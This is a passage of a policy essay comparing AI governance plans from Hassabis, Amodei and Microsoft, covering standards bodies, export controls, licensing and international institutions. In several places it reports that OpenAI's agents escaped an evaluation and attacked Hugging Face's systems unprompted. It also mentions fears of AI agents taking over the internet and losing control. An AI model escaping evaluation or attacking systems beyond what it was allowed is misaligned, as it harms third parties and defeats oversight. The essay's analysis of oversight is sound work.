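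Hassabis wrote that the body would regularly update the benchmarks to keep pace with AI. If this means raising the threshold whenever the best models improve, a model that was at the frontier last year would fall below it while being no less dangerous. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months open-source models might have today's worrying cyber capabilities, along with more serious biological and nuclear ones. He had told Stebbings that such models usually run about six months behind the frontier. A rising threshold might therefore exempt the models he was worried about. To cover them, the body would have to keep the threshold at the level where the danger begins, and the number of models above it would grow every year.

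Frontier Labs would share each new model with the body up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. The body would test for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and other fields, working with federal agencies and the US national laboratories on national security. It would also look for signs of deception and attempts to get around safety guardrails, and check that a model's reasoning was in words people can read.

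The laboratories would help design the tests at first. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, because a developer that knows the questions can train a model to answer them without making it safer. The body might revise the tests every quarter.

Once the procedure had proved "effective and robust", frontier models, including foreign and open-source ones, would have to pass it before being deployed in the United States. Hassabis did not say who would decide whether the procedure had met that standard, or what legal authority the body would use. FINRA can discipline brokers because federal law requires most of them to belong to it. An AI body would need similar legal backing, but the Los Angeles Times pointed out that Congress had yet to pass any significant law regulating AI.

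A review before release also misses whatever happens before a company offers its model. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from an evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* notes that this and several similar incidents occurred in testing, before the systems reached any customers. Hassabis would encourage Frontier Labs to maintain strong internal security and vet key staff, but he did not propose inspecting their research. The IAEA, by contrast, inspects nuclear plants while they are operating.

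Industry would provide most of the body's funding, which the essay argues must be large enough to hire leading experts and pay for large-scale testing. Its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers, and Hassabis told Axios that independent members should hold the majority. This would give some protection against regulatory capture, although the essay does not say who would appoint the members.

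The last power, and the most surprising for a body modelled on a brokers' regulator, is to coordinate "a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs" if the situation became serious enough. This is closer to OpenAI's 2023 idea of a speed limit than to anything Hassabis told the Guardian. Federal oversight would help, because competitors who agree among themselves to hold back a product risk breaking antitrust law. But the body's main sanction would be to keep a model out of the American market, so a Chinese laboratory that did not sell there could carry on. In January Hassabis had said a pause by the West alone would be useless, and the essay does not explain how a slowdown run from the United States would avoid the same objection.

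### What is left of the three bodies?

Hassabis discussed other countries in the essay after describing the whole procedure. He wrote that the American effort would be "a strong starting point for creating shared international standards on Frontier AI". Ideally, it would also "spur the international community to reach a consensus" on managing the worst risks while giving everyone access to AI's benefits. He gave no dates and did not say which countries should begin or where they would meet.

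Hassabis's essay doesn't name the IPCC, CERN or the IAEA. It proposes no panel to assess research for governments, as the IPCC does, and no laboratory like CERN, though its closing call to bring "the best minds together" recalls the CERN comparison in his Davos interview. It does include checks like the IAEA's, but an American organisation would carry them out. He wanted this auditing to begin within months, whereas in 2023 it had been the last and least certain of the steps he suggested.

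Hassabis may have stopped using the IPCC comparison partly because governments had already set up a scientific panel, the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. According to Biometric Update, the panel called the Hugging Face incident "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of a path to losing control of AI.

### Does the standards body exist?

The first reactions were positive. Altman called the plan "thoughtful" and Elon Musk called it a good starting point for discussion, the Los Angeles Times reported. Hassabis said that Altman and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had compatible ideas but that the industry had needed "something concrete rather than abstract". One AI leader, speaking anonymously, warned that the industry's agreement would not be enough unless the government also agreed.

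On 15 September OpenAI confirmed it was working with Anthropic and Google to create a standards body, and said the idea came from Hassabis's proposal. According to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, the talks had begun before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called for companies to coordinate. Altman said the industry should be able to coordinate and give itself enough time to develop AI safely.

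Others disliked the idea of three large companies writing the rules. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agreed that AI needed guardrails, and said the dispute was over who wrote them and whose interests they protected. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reported that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted binding international rules instead of voluntary industry standards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that President Donald Trump had dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes".

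By 24 September, the three companies planned to found the body themselves, without government oversight, and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan's (2026) summary of that report, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors.

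Both reports rely on unnamed people familiar with the plan, and Stan's outlet, The Next Web, had not verified it independently. If they are accurate, the new body would be much less like FINRA than the one Hassabis proposed. A company that disliked the Authority's findings could presumably leave, whereas a broker that FINRA expels cannot simply keep trading with the public. The Authority would have no power to keep a model off the American market, so the compulsory stage of Hassabis's plan would still have to wait for the government. It would also be harder to defend against Gomez's charge, because no public official would supervise the companies that paid for it.

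There was no sign of a launch by early December 2026. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was still calling for industry-wide standards and common limits on development, according to do Rosario's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (2026). Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and three other companies had by then signed a voluntary accord with the White House. On 3 December they agreed to set up internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the month, and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported. Under these terms each company hires its own auditor, whereas Hassabis wanted one body to give every frontier model the same tests.

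### A retreat, or the first stage?

Readers can reasonably see the July 2026 essay as a retreat from the October 2023 interview. Hassabis had proposed three international bodies, and now he proposed an American one, with a few sentences of hope about the rest of the world. China had no clear reason to heed his call, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*. In November OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, which Canada, France and four other countries also backed, but Google did not, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Google's absence is weak evidence of a retreat by Hassabis, because he may not have made the company's decision. He has also supported a compact that Britain proposed.

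But his other interviews of 2026 suggest that he was still interested in an international agency. He asked for something like CERN in January and something like the IAEA by April, only months before the essay appeared. The interview with Stebbings also suggests how the plans could work together. If national institutes are to send test results to an international agency, each leading country needs a competent tester, and the Standards Body could be the American one. Its rules would apply to any frontier model sold in the United States, including those from foreign developers. The Federal Aviation Administration has influenced other countries' airlines in much the same way.

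Hassabis therefore seems to have changed how he hopes to reach an international system, having concluded that waiting for general agreement would produce nothing and that the United States could begin alone. His plan is close to OpenAI's sequence of 2023 and has the same weakness, because nothing in it makes the international stage happen. In the essay, he does not offer foreign institutes a role in the testing or propose that countries recognise each other's results. Either offer would give other governments a reason to join, and would make it much easier to believe that the American effort is a first stage.

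Aviation shows that this route can work but can be slow. The United States began certifying aircraft in the 1920s, but governments did not agree on the convention that created the International Civil Aviation Organization until 1944. Hassabis thinks AGI is "probably only a few short years away".

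## Why has Anthropic put export controls and national law first?

Dario Amodei's main proposals since 2023 have not included a body like the IAEA. He or one of his co-founders may have praised the idea in an interview, but unlike OpenAI in 2023, Anthropic did not build its policy around an international agency. It therefore has not retreated from global oversight. Amodei started with American measures, and by late 2026 he was asking for more cooperation with China than he had thought realistic that January.

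He wants the United States to start with export controls and national law. Export controls, which restrict sales abroad of advanced chips and the machines that make them, would keep China behind. National law would make American companies use that lead to build AI more safely.

### Chips and safety tests in 2023

Amodei testified to a Senate subcommittee in July 2023, two months after Sam Altman cited the IAEA as a precedent before the same panel. Amodei's first recommendation was to secure the AI supply chain, from chip-making equipment to the files of finished models, so that the United States would keep its lead. His second was a system of testing and auditing that would require new models to pass safety tests before release. He compared AI models to cars and aircraft, which are useful but can kill people if badly designed. He also wanted public money for research into testing, which he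 thought was a science in its infancy.

These were all jobs for the American government. The same month, Jack Clark told the UN Security Council that governments needed to be able to test AI systems, but he did not ask for an international inspectorate either.

Over the next two years Amodei scaled back his request to transparency rules, which would require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. Anthropic repeated this position around the time of the Paris summit in February 2025. Amodei later explained that a law written before the dangers had taken shape would probably have burdened companies while missing the risks that mattered. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reports that in June 2025 he opposed a Republican plan to ban state AI laws for ten years and asked for a federal transparency standard.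 Any retreat by Anthropic after 2023 was from compulsory domestic testing, which it supported again in 2026.

### From chip controls to a bargain

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei described how chip controls might eventually lead to an international settlement. A coalition of democracies would secure its own supply of chips and deny them to its adversaries. It would use the resulting clear, perhaps temporary, lead in AI to gain military superiority. It would also offer to share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would see that they were better off accepting the same terms than continuing to compete.

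Amodei compared this offer to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 plan to share civilian nuclear technology. The IAEA grew out of that plan, so Amodei was drawing on the same history as Altman, but he included only the offer of technology and not the inspectors. Under his bargain the weaker side also gives up competing, whereas both sides usually accept limits under an arms control treaty.

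The plan depends on chip controls working, and in January 2025 many people concluded that they had failed. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had released a model close to the best American ones at what looked like a fraction of the cost. Amodei replied in an essay on DeepSeek and export controls, estimating that the cost of reaching a given level of performance was already falling about fourfold a year. A cheaper model some months behind the leaders was therefore roughly in line with that trend. Companies also spend such savings on building better models. He expected that AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027 and need millions of chips, and he thought well-enforced controls could stop China from getting that many.

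He told ChinaTalk, a publication on China and technology, that three to five American companies and now one Chinese company, DeepSeek, could make models at or near the frontier. He said DeepSeek would need a sufficient supply of chips to stay there. Tarun Chhabra, who leads Anthropic's national security policy, took the same view in Senate testimony that December. Chhabra (2025) named energy, talent and computing power as the critical resources, and argued that China lagged meaningfully only in computing power. If he is right, chip controls are the best way to hold China back, but they will stop working once China can make enough good chips itself.

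In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei argued that a lead over autocracies would give democracies time to build AI more carefully. He thought it impossible to stop AI development or slow it substantially, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back, but denying autocracies chips for a few years would provide that time. He remained sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, with a possible exception for biological weapons, since dictatorships do not want bioterrorist attacks either.

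The buffer from chip controls does not help if American companies use it to race each other, and the controls do not oblige them to use it for safety. Amodei therefore also wanted a common legal framework for companies in democracies. He needs both policies because a strict national law without chip controls might let a less careful Chinese company overtake the American ones.

### An aviation regulator for AI

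By June 2026 Amodei thought the dangers were clear enough for binding regulation. He considered the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model the best evidence. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposed regulating AI much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft.

Under his plan, a qualified third party would have to test every model above a threshold of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three dangers worse. If a model posed unacceptable risks, the government could block its release, or have it withdrawn if it was already on the market. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Developers would also have to protect their models from theft and report safety incidents promptly.

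Hassabis wanted his industry-funded body to begin with voluntary tests, while Amodei wanted compulsory ones and a public authority that could act on the results. Amodei's threshold is based on computing power, which a developer can measure before anyone tests the model, so it is easier to apply than Hassabis's. But it would go out of date sooner.

Amodei also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. In July, after Washington suddenly restricted Anthropic's models, Fortune (2026) said the Trump administration was restricting and selectively releasing advanced systems "with few rules or transparency".

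He acknowledged that the most powerful systems might soon be more like nuclear weapons material than aircraft, and that governments might then need more aggressive measures. He did not suggest an international inspectorate, though it would be an obvious candidate. He preferred to design rules for dangers already emerging and prepare governments to respond faster to new ones.

### A coalition of sovereign states

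For the rest of the world, Amodei proposed a coalition that would start with like-minded democracies. Its members would share chips and chip-making equipment freely and deny them to adversaries. They would defend each other against hostile uses of AI and spread its economic benefits among themselves, for instance by harmonising how they approve new medicines. They would also have to reject AI-powered repression.

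On safety, he wanted countries to adopt compatible standards, so that companies would not face contradictory rules and regulators could learn from one another. Each member would keep "full authority over its own affairs". National regulators would cooperate, but no international body would audit their work, unlike in aviation, where the International Civil Aviation Organization audits national regulators.

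The US-led forum that Altman proposed the following month offers countries a similar reason to join. But it would involve auditing and certifying companies, a task Amodei did not give his coalition. Amodei hoped the whole world would eventually join his coalition, but China's present government could hardly meet his condition on repression. The Decoder, a technology news site, called Amodei's plan "Cold War logic in AI clothing".

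### Pacing the frontier

On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on companies to improve their models more slowly. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, contrasted this with Amodei's position in January. Amodei said he had changed his position because AI was speeding up the development of its own successors (recursive self-improvement) and because OpenAI's agents had just attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of such agents could take over the entire internet.

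He stood by his 2023 opposition to a pause. He wrote that the models of that time were so weak that studying them to make later ones safe would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. That may also help explain why he did not ask for an international inspectorate.

His plan had three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each company would give outside experts, such as the non-profit METR, the kind of access its employees have. They would check how it trains its models as well as how the finished models behave.
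2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible", and take seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

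Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. The evaluators are the closest thing in Amodei's plans to IAEA inspectors, and in some ways they would see more, because they would work inside the company all the time. By November, METR had used such access to review Anthropic's internal data and interview its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. But Anthropic had invited METR. If the United States and China agreed to slow down, each would need evaluators it trusted inside the other's companies, and Amodei's first two steps do not provide them.

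In July, employees of the leading laboratories had already published an open letter, also called "Pacing the Frontier", that called for tools that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. Fortune reported that the signatories wanted these tools built with international coordination. Amodei, by contrast, put global coordination last, although he noted that the steps did not have to happen strictly in order.

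Amodei needed the American and Chinese governments, and neither was receptive. Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese state newspaper Global Times accused Amodei of trying to preserve American dominance and exclude China from global AI governance, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

### A speed limit in American law

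On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned from voluntary steps to legislation. He wanted Congress to require risk assessments, independent tests and embedded evaluators, and to give the government the power to stop dangerous work. He still thought a complete halt to AI development was neither feasible nor desirable.

In June, Amodei asked for authorities to have the power to block releases. He now wants them to be able to stop a company from training a model or using it internally as well, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). A regulator could then act on dangers that arise during testing, as in the Hugging Face attack. Hassabis's review before release would miss those dangers.

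Amodei also proposed that a company wait 60 to 90 days after finishing a significantly more capable model before using it to improve the next generation. The responsible agency could extend the wait, and the rule would have narrow exceptions for safety and security work. He compared the rule to the control rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

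The wait would have little effect on a company whose models take a year to build, but it would have more as AI speeds up research. When each model helps build the next, each generation takes the development time plus the wait. Even if development took almost no time, there could be only about six generations a year with a 60-day wait, or four with a 90-day wait. The wait wouldn't limit how much each generation improves, and a company could keep using its older models in the meantime.

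Amodei's rule would be easier to check than the yearly cap on capability growth that OpenAI's founders suggested in 2023. It mainly requires tracking dates, though someone would also have to decide when a model is significantly better than the last and check what researchers are using it for. Embedded evaluators could do the checking.

Amodei's last principle would tie progress to safety. The law could limit the computing power companies use to make models more capable, or block a model that reaches a certain level of ability without adequate safeguards. UA.News reports that he preferred the second method and wanted the agency to set the levels. Altman and Greg Brockman proposed something similar the same day but did not say who would enforce it.

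Anthropic has begun to apply some of this to itself. It postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, and it is testing a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. The 14 days are less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants in law.

He opposed broad federal pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. He argued that federal rules should be a minimum and that states should mostly be free to go further. Mowshowitz (2026), who often criticises Anthropic, strongly agreed in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. But according to UA.News, a leaked draft of a bill that Anthropic was promoting had raised doubts on this point in October, and one of the company's lobbyists had promised to revise it.

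David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had already accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in 2025. The accusation does not fit the November proposals very well, because a compulsory wait and a power to stop training would restrict frontier companies most, including Anthropic. The commercial advantage is clearer in the chip controls, which hold back Chinese competitors.

### The export bills and the allies

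Amodei backed three bills that lawmakers were trying to attach to the annual defence legislation. According to The Business Times, one would require closer tracking of Nvidia's AI chips abroad, another would tighten restrictions on the chip-making equipment China can buy, and the third would ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. OpenAI also supported all three, so by this point support for export controls no longer set Anthropic apart.

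The bill on equipment, the MATCH Act, shows how hard it might be to build a coalition of sovereign democracies around chip controls. According to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, a piece opposing the bill in the opinion newsletter amuse on X, the Senate version gives Washington 150 days, extendable once by up to 90 days, to get allies to adopt equivalent restrictions. If diplomacy fails, the Commerce Department must impose American rules. The European Union has objected, and so has the government of the Netherlands, home to ASML, the leading maker of the lithography machines that print circuits on chips.

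In June Amodei promised coalition members full authority over their own affairs, but in the same essay he praised the MATCH Act, under which allies must either copy American export rules or have Washington impose them. An ally in that position does not have full authority over its exports. An international body in which allies had a vote would be slower, but it might make the controls easier for them to accept.

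Over three years Amodei has asked for more international cooperation, though he has left it to governments to arrange:

| Testimony or essay | Cooperation with other countries | New international body |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 testimony | Not among the three main recommendations | None |
| October 2024 essay | Coalition of democracies that others may join on its terms | None |
| January 2026 essay | Denial of chips to autocracies; possible restraint on biological weapons | None |
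| June 2026 essay | Compatible safety standards, shared chips, mutual defence | None; states keep full authority |
| September 2026 essay | Agreement among democracies, then with authoritarian governments if possible | None named, though somebody would have to verify compliance |
| November 2026 essay | Safety coordination with China while export controls stay in place | None named |

### Does holding China back make agreement harder?

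*A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, argues that the American approach to China risks causing conflict and undoing progress towards a global framework for AI safety. The same worry arises in arms races, where one side takes a step it considers defensive and the other sees it as a threat and responds.

China's most obvious response to chip controls is to make its own chips, which would also weaken any future international agency. The penalty in Haydn Belfield's plan for an IAEA for AI is a ban on chip imports. The ban will not influence a country with its own chip industry, and it will not influence a country that is already cut off unless somebody offers to restore its supply.

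In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. He asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage, and why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to provide that advantage. Amodei needs to answer the second question in particular, because he himself warns that companies could lose control of their systems, and a lead is worth having only if the leader can control what it builds.

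Amodei argues that export controls make the race less dangerous, because a country that is well ahead has time to be careful. Trump has cited the risk that China will catch up to argue for lighter regulation, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Amodei would remove that argument by blocking exports of chips and equipment to China and cutting off its remote access to data centres. He would also act against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. He wrote in 2025 that he wanted to prevent authoritarian countries from gaining military dominance and did not want to deny them AI's benefits in science and medicine.

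This is a reasonable answer to the charge that controls force American companies to hurry. It is much weaker as an account of how an agreement would come about, because it gives China no reason to sign one. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should threaten to throttle trade to get a deal that binds both sides. The chip controls Amodei supports could provide similar leverage, but only if Washington were prepared to relax them in return for concessions. Amodei promises to maintain export controls while seeking cooperation, so it is unclear what he would offer China.

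The size of the American lead over China also limits how long companies could slow down without falling behind. In September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. But in November he estimated that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If China kept up its pace, a slowdown of one to two years would use up the whole lead, and probably more.

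ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives a more hopeful estimate. It puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, and 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy and would slow down too. On this view, the United States could regulate its companies without first reaching an agreement with China, which would support Amodei's decision to begin with national law. But even 14 months would cover only the shorter end of the delay he hoped for.

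Export controls have not stopped the US and Chinese governments from talking. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei praised those steps in his November essay. Each government would decide what to report over the hotline, and neither would have to admit inspectors.

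## Which international institutions did Microsoft take as models?

Like Anthropic, Microsoft wanted national law to come first, but it paid much more attention to how countries' rules would fit together. It most often cited the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) as a model, which sets common standards and leaves governments to enforce them. Microsoft sells software and cloud computing around the world, so it would benefit if national regulators accepted one another's approvals.

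### A licence for the model and another for the data centre

Brad Smith published Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023) on 25 May 2023, three days after OpenAI's founders called for an international agency. He outlined it at an event in Washington, according to GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI’s rewards and minimize its risks?* His blueprint had five points:

- build on existing government safety frameworks, starting with a voluntary one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology;
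- require "safety brakes" on AI that controls critical infrastructure such as power grids, so that people can always shut it down;
- regulate applications, models and data centres separately;
- make AI more transparent, and give academics and non-profits access to it;
- bring governments and companies together to use AI on social problems.

The third point contained the most new regulation. Smith thought existing law covered many applications. A bank that discriminates in approving mortgages breaks the law whether or not it uses AI. But he wanted a new government agency to license highly capable models and the data centres used to train and run them. He endorsed the licensing regime that Sam Altman had requested from the Senate the week before.

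To get a licence, a developer might have to give notice of large training runs, look for dangerous capabilities, and let internal and outside experts test the model before release. It would also have to monitor the model afterwards. Smith suggested starting with a threshold based on computing power and soon replacing it with one based on capability, but he gave no figure for either.

Smith considered data centres a good place to enforce the rules because highly capable models need so much specialised equipment. A licensed data centre operator would protect models from theft and could help enforce export controls. If an AI system was running a power grid and its safety brakes failed, the data centre operator could step in.

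He also borrowed the "know your customer" rule from banking, which requires banks to verify their customers' identities, assess their risk and watch for suspicious transactions. Smith extended it to three duties, which he called KY3C. Developers would have to know the cloud that runs their models, and companies would have to know the customers who use those models for sensitive purposes. The third duty was to label AI-generated content so that the public could recognise it. Data-centre operators might also report any customer whose use of computing power looked like a large training run.

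Microsoft had a commercial interest in this plan. It had built the Iowa supercomputer, with more than 10,000 advanced graphics processors, on which OpenAI developed GPT-4, and it would have been one of the first companies to apply for a data-centre licence. If developers can use only licensed data centres, companies that can afford to meet the conditions will get more business. Smith said developers could also build their own data centres and get them licensed, but he offered Microsoft's expertise to help governments decide which models to regulate. Regulatory capture is therefore a reasonable worry, although the licences would have put Microsoft under much closer supervision.

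Smith said little about other countries. One of the three goals of licensing was to provide "a footing for international cooperation" among countries with similar safety and security aims. He argued that national measures would not be enough, because anyone with access to a model's files can easily move them across a border. He also offered to support opening a proposed American research computing programme to academics in allied countries.

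He did not propose an international agency. This doesn't show that he opposed OpenAI's idea, which was only three days old, and he mentioned that OpenAI had "important forthcoming contributions" on licensing. But his plan could work in one country at a time. Microsoft also published editions of *Governing AI* for Japan and India, with much the same five points.

### From Brussels to New York without a refit

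A month later, in Brussels, Smith (2023) used *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally* to call for a multilateral framework connecting national rules, so that a system certified as safe in one jurisdiction could also qualify as safe in another. He pointed out that aviation already works this way, because ICAO's common standards mean nobody has to refit an aeroplane in mid-flight between Brussels and New York.

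He wanted the European Union, the United States, the other G7 members, India and Indonesia to agree on shared principles first, and did not list China among them. The G7 would draw up a voluntary code that included safety brakes and licences for highly capable models, and the countries that signed it would write these into their own systems.

Smith also wrote that some high-risk systems "could require additional international regulatory agencies", perhaps modelled on ICAO. This is the closest he came in these 2023 proposals to asking for an international AI agency. OpenAI's founders wanted to exempt everything below the frontier, but Smith's high-risk systems included those that run water supplies or could seriously violate people's rights, and some of these might be ordinary software. An agency like ICAO would also have much less power over companies than the one OpenAI proposed.

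Smith kept asking for national licensing. In September 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that he supported Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley's bipartisan framework, which included licences and an independent oversight body.

Satya Nadella put more emphasis on international regulation at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024. He called a global approach very desirable because AI posed global challenges that needed global norms and standards. He thought rules would be hard to enforce without them. Countries can agree on norms and standards without creating a new agency, and four months later Microsoft explained how they might do so.

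### Seven institutions and their lessons

In October 2023 Microsoft invited experts on several international institutions to a workshop at its headquarters. It published their case studies and its own recommendations in May 2024 as *Global Governance* (2024). Besides the four bodies already featured in the debate, the volume covers three from finance. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets rules against money laundering, the Basel Committee sets standards for banks, and the Financial Stability Board monitors threats to the financial system as a whole.

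| Institution | Lesson for AI | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| ICAO | Set common standards and let governments enforce them | Politics can slow it down, and it cannot punish a state directly |
| CERN | Share the cost of equipment and publish the results | Only states are members, so companies would need some other status |
| IAEA | Offer technical help in return for inspections | Inspections are not compulsory for the five recognised nuclear-weapon states |
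| IPCC | Build scientific agreement on questions that policymakers need answered | Governments do not have to act on it |
| FATF | Have countries review one another and let markets punish the laggards | Bodies of this kind often work best among a few like-minded states |
| Basel Committee | Keep standards outside treaties, so that regulators can revise them quickly | It relies mostly on reputation to secure compliance |
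| Financial Stability Board | Look out for new dangers and coordinate the response | Governments created it only after the crisis of 2008 |

Microsoft concluded that asking which jobs needed doing was more useful than asking which institution suited AI best. It named four jobs: managing the gravest risks, setting standards, building scientific agreement, and widening access to AI. It expected a network of "existing and new processes and institutions" to share them. This left room for a new agency, but Microsoft did not recommend one, and most of its concrete proposals would link national bodies. Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, had already observed in March that the search for a single institutional solution had faded.

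Julia Morse, the political scientist who wrote the volume's comparative chapter, gave a good reason not to insist on a treaty. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has no legal status, yet its recommendations have spread to about 200 economies. It publishes lists of countries that fall short, and banks elsewhere impose higher costs and delays on clients from those countries. The UN Security Council has far more legal power but rarely uses it. Morse recommended starting with a narrow subject on which rivals agree, such as preventing the use of AI to make biological weapons, and leaving military AI until later.

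The chapter on ICAO, by the aviation lawyers David Heffernan and Rachel Schwartz, gives an example of a national regulator enforcing ICAO standards. In May 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) downgraded Mexico's aviation safety rating after an audit found that the country's oversight did not meet those standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add any. The FAA gave Mexico technical help and restored the rating in September 2023.

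The United States, the world's largest market for air travel, could put similar pressure on a country whose companies wanted to sell AI to Americans. But no other government has that much leverage over the United States, whose companies build most of the leading models.

ICAO has also done much better on safety than on subjects where its members' interests conflict. When it set up a scheme to limit aircraft emissions, China and Russia refused to join the voluntary first phase, and the European Union threatened to go back to its own rules. Every government wants to prevent air crashes, and probably AI-assisted epidemics too. A rule that slowed the leading developers would be more like the emissions scheme, because it would hurt some countries much more than others.

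Trevor Findlay, who wrote on the IAEA, criticized the agency for having long avoided close involvement with the nuclear industry. Microsoft would welcome this criticism. But Findlay also explained that the nuclear industry of the 1950s was small and run almost entirely by governments, whereas private companies lead in AI, so regulators would find it harder to do without the companies' expertise.

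### Checking a training run without inspectors

For the most serious risks, Microsoft proposed a network of national AI safety institutes that would develop common standards and tests. Each government would apply these to its own companies, and other countries could then accept that government's approval, as Smith had suggested in Brussels. Microsoft expected this to reassure governments that feared foreign inspectors would leak sensitive information.

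The institutes would first have to agree on which models to cover. At the time, the United States required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations), while the European Union had set its threshold for extra duties at 10²⁵. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have exceeded only the European threshold. Microsoft again hoped that capability tests would eventually supplement or replace both thresholds.

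Governments could find undeclared training runs by comparing two sets of reports:

1. A developer would notify its home government before training a highly capable model.
2. It would show proof of this to the company supplying the computing power.
3. The supplier would tell its own government that a customer was using a very large amount of computing power.
4. The governments would exchange information and match the supplier's report with the developer's notice.

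If a supplier reported a large training run that no developer had given notice of, officials would know to investigate. In a later stage, governments would license the suppliers. A supplier could then serve only developers whose home governments had approved their models under the common safety standards.

This is a clever way to check a declaration without sending in inspectors, and it develops the customer checks Smith proposed in 2023. But the two reports are useful only if they come from independent sources. Google would be both developer and supplier because it trains its models in its own data centres, as would Microsoft when it trained its own models. A government could also ignore a missing notice to protect a national champion, whereas an IAEA inspector works for neither the company nor its government.

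The scheme also depended on governments wanting the information. In January 2025 President Donald Trump revoked the executive order that contained the American reporting requirement, so the United States no longer had a general reporting rule to connect with Europe's.

### Suleyman's panel of experts

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now leads Microsoft's work on superintelligence, made his best-known proposal in October 2023, before he joined the company. He was then chief executive of Inflection, a chatbot start-up. In the Financial Times, he and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, called for an AI panel inspired by the IPCC. Its independent experts would tell governments what AI could do, how quickly it was improving and what dangers to expect.

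Suleyman and Schmidt warned against rushing into regulation before lawmakers understood the technology. Hassabis also took the IPCC as a model that month, but he saw a panel as only the first step. An AI panel would depend on companies for much of the evidence about frontier models, and they could choose what to disclose. The IPCC does not have this problem because climate scientists publish most of the evidence it needs.

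Suleyman thought more than a panel was needed. In a Foreign Affairs essay a few months earlier, he and the political scientist Ian Bremmer had also proposed arms-control talks between the United States and China, and a body like the Financial Stability Board to respond to AI crises. Microsoft later cited another article by the two men for the principle that safety rules should be "impermeable", or free of gaps, a standard that is hard to meet in a network that countries can decline to join.

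Mustafa Suleyman joined Microsoft in March 2024 to run its consumer AI business. Since then he has said more about how to design safe systems than about international institutions. In a November 2025 essay he argued for "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable AI that serves people and stays within limits. He asked how anyone could contain a system designed to keep getting smarter than its makers. The next month he said that Microsoft would stop developing a system that threatened to escape its control.

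That promise would bind only Microsoft, but Suleyman also became much more willing to see governments act. In 2023 he wanted them to understand AI before they regulated it, and in late 2026 he said there was no path forward without regulation. National governments could regulate AI on their own, though, so his statement was not necessarily a call for an international agency.

### What changed in 2025?

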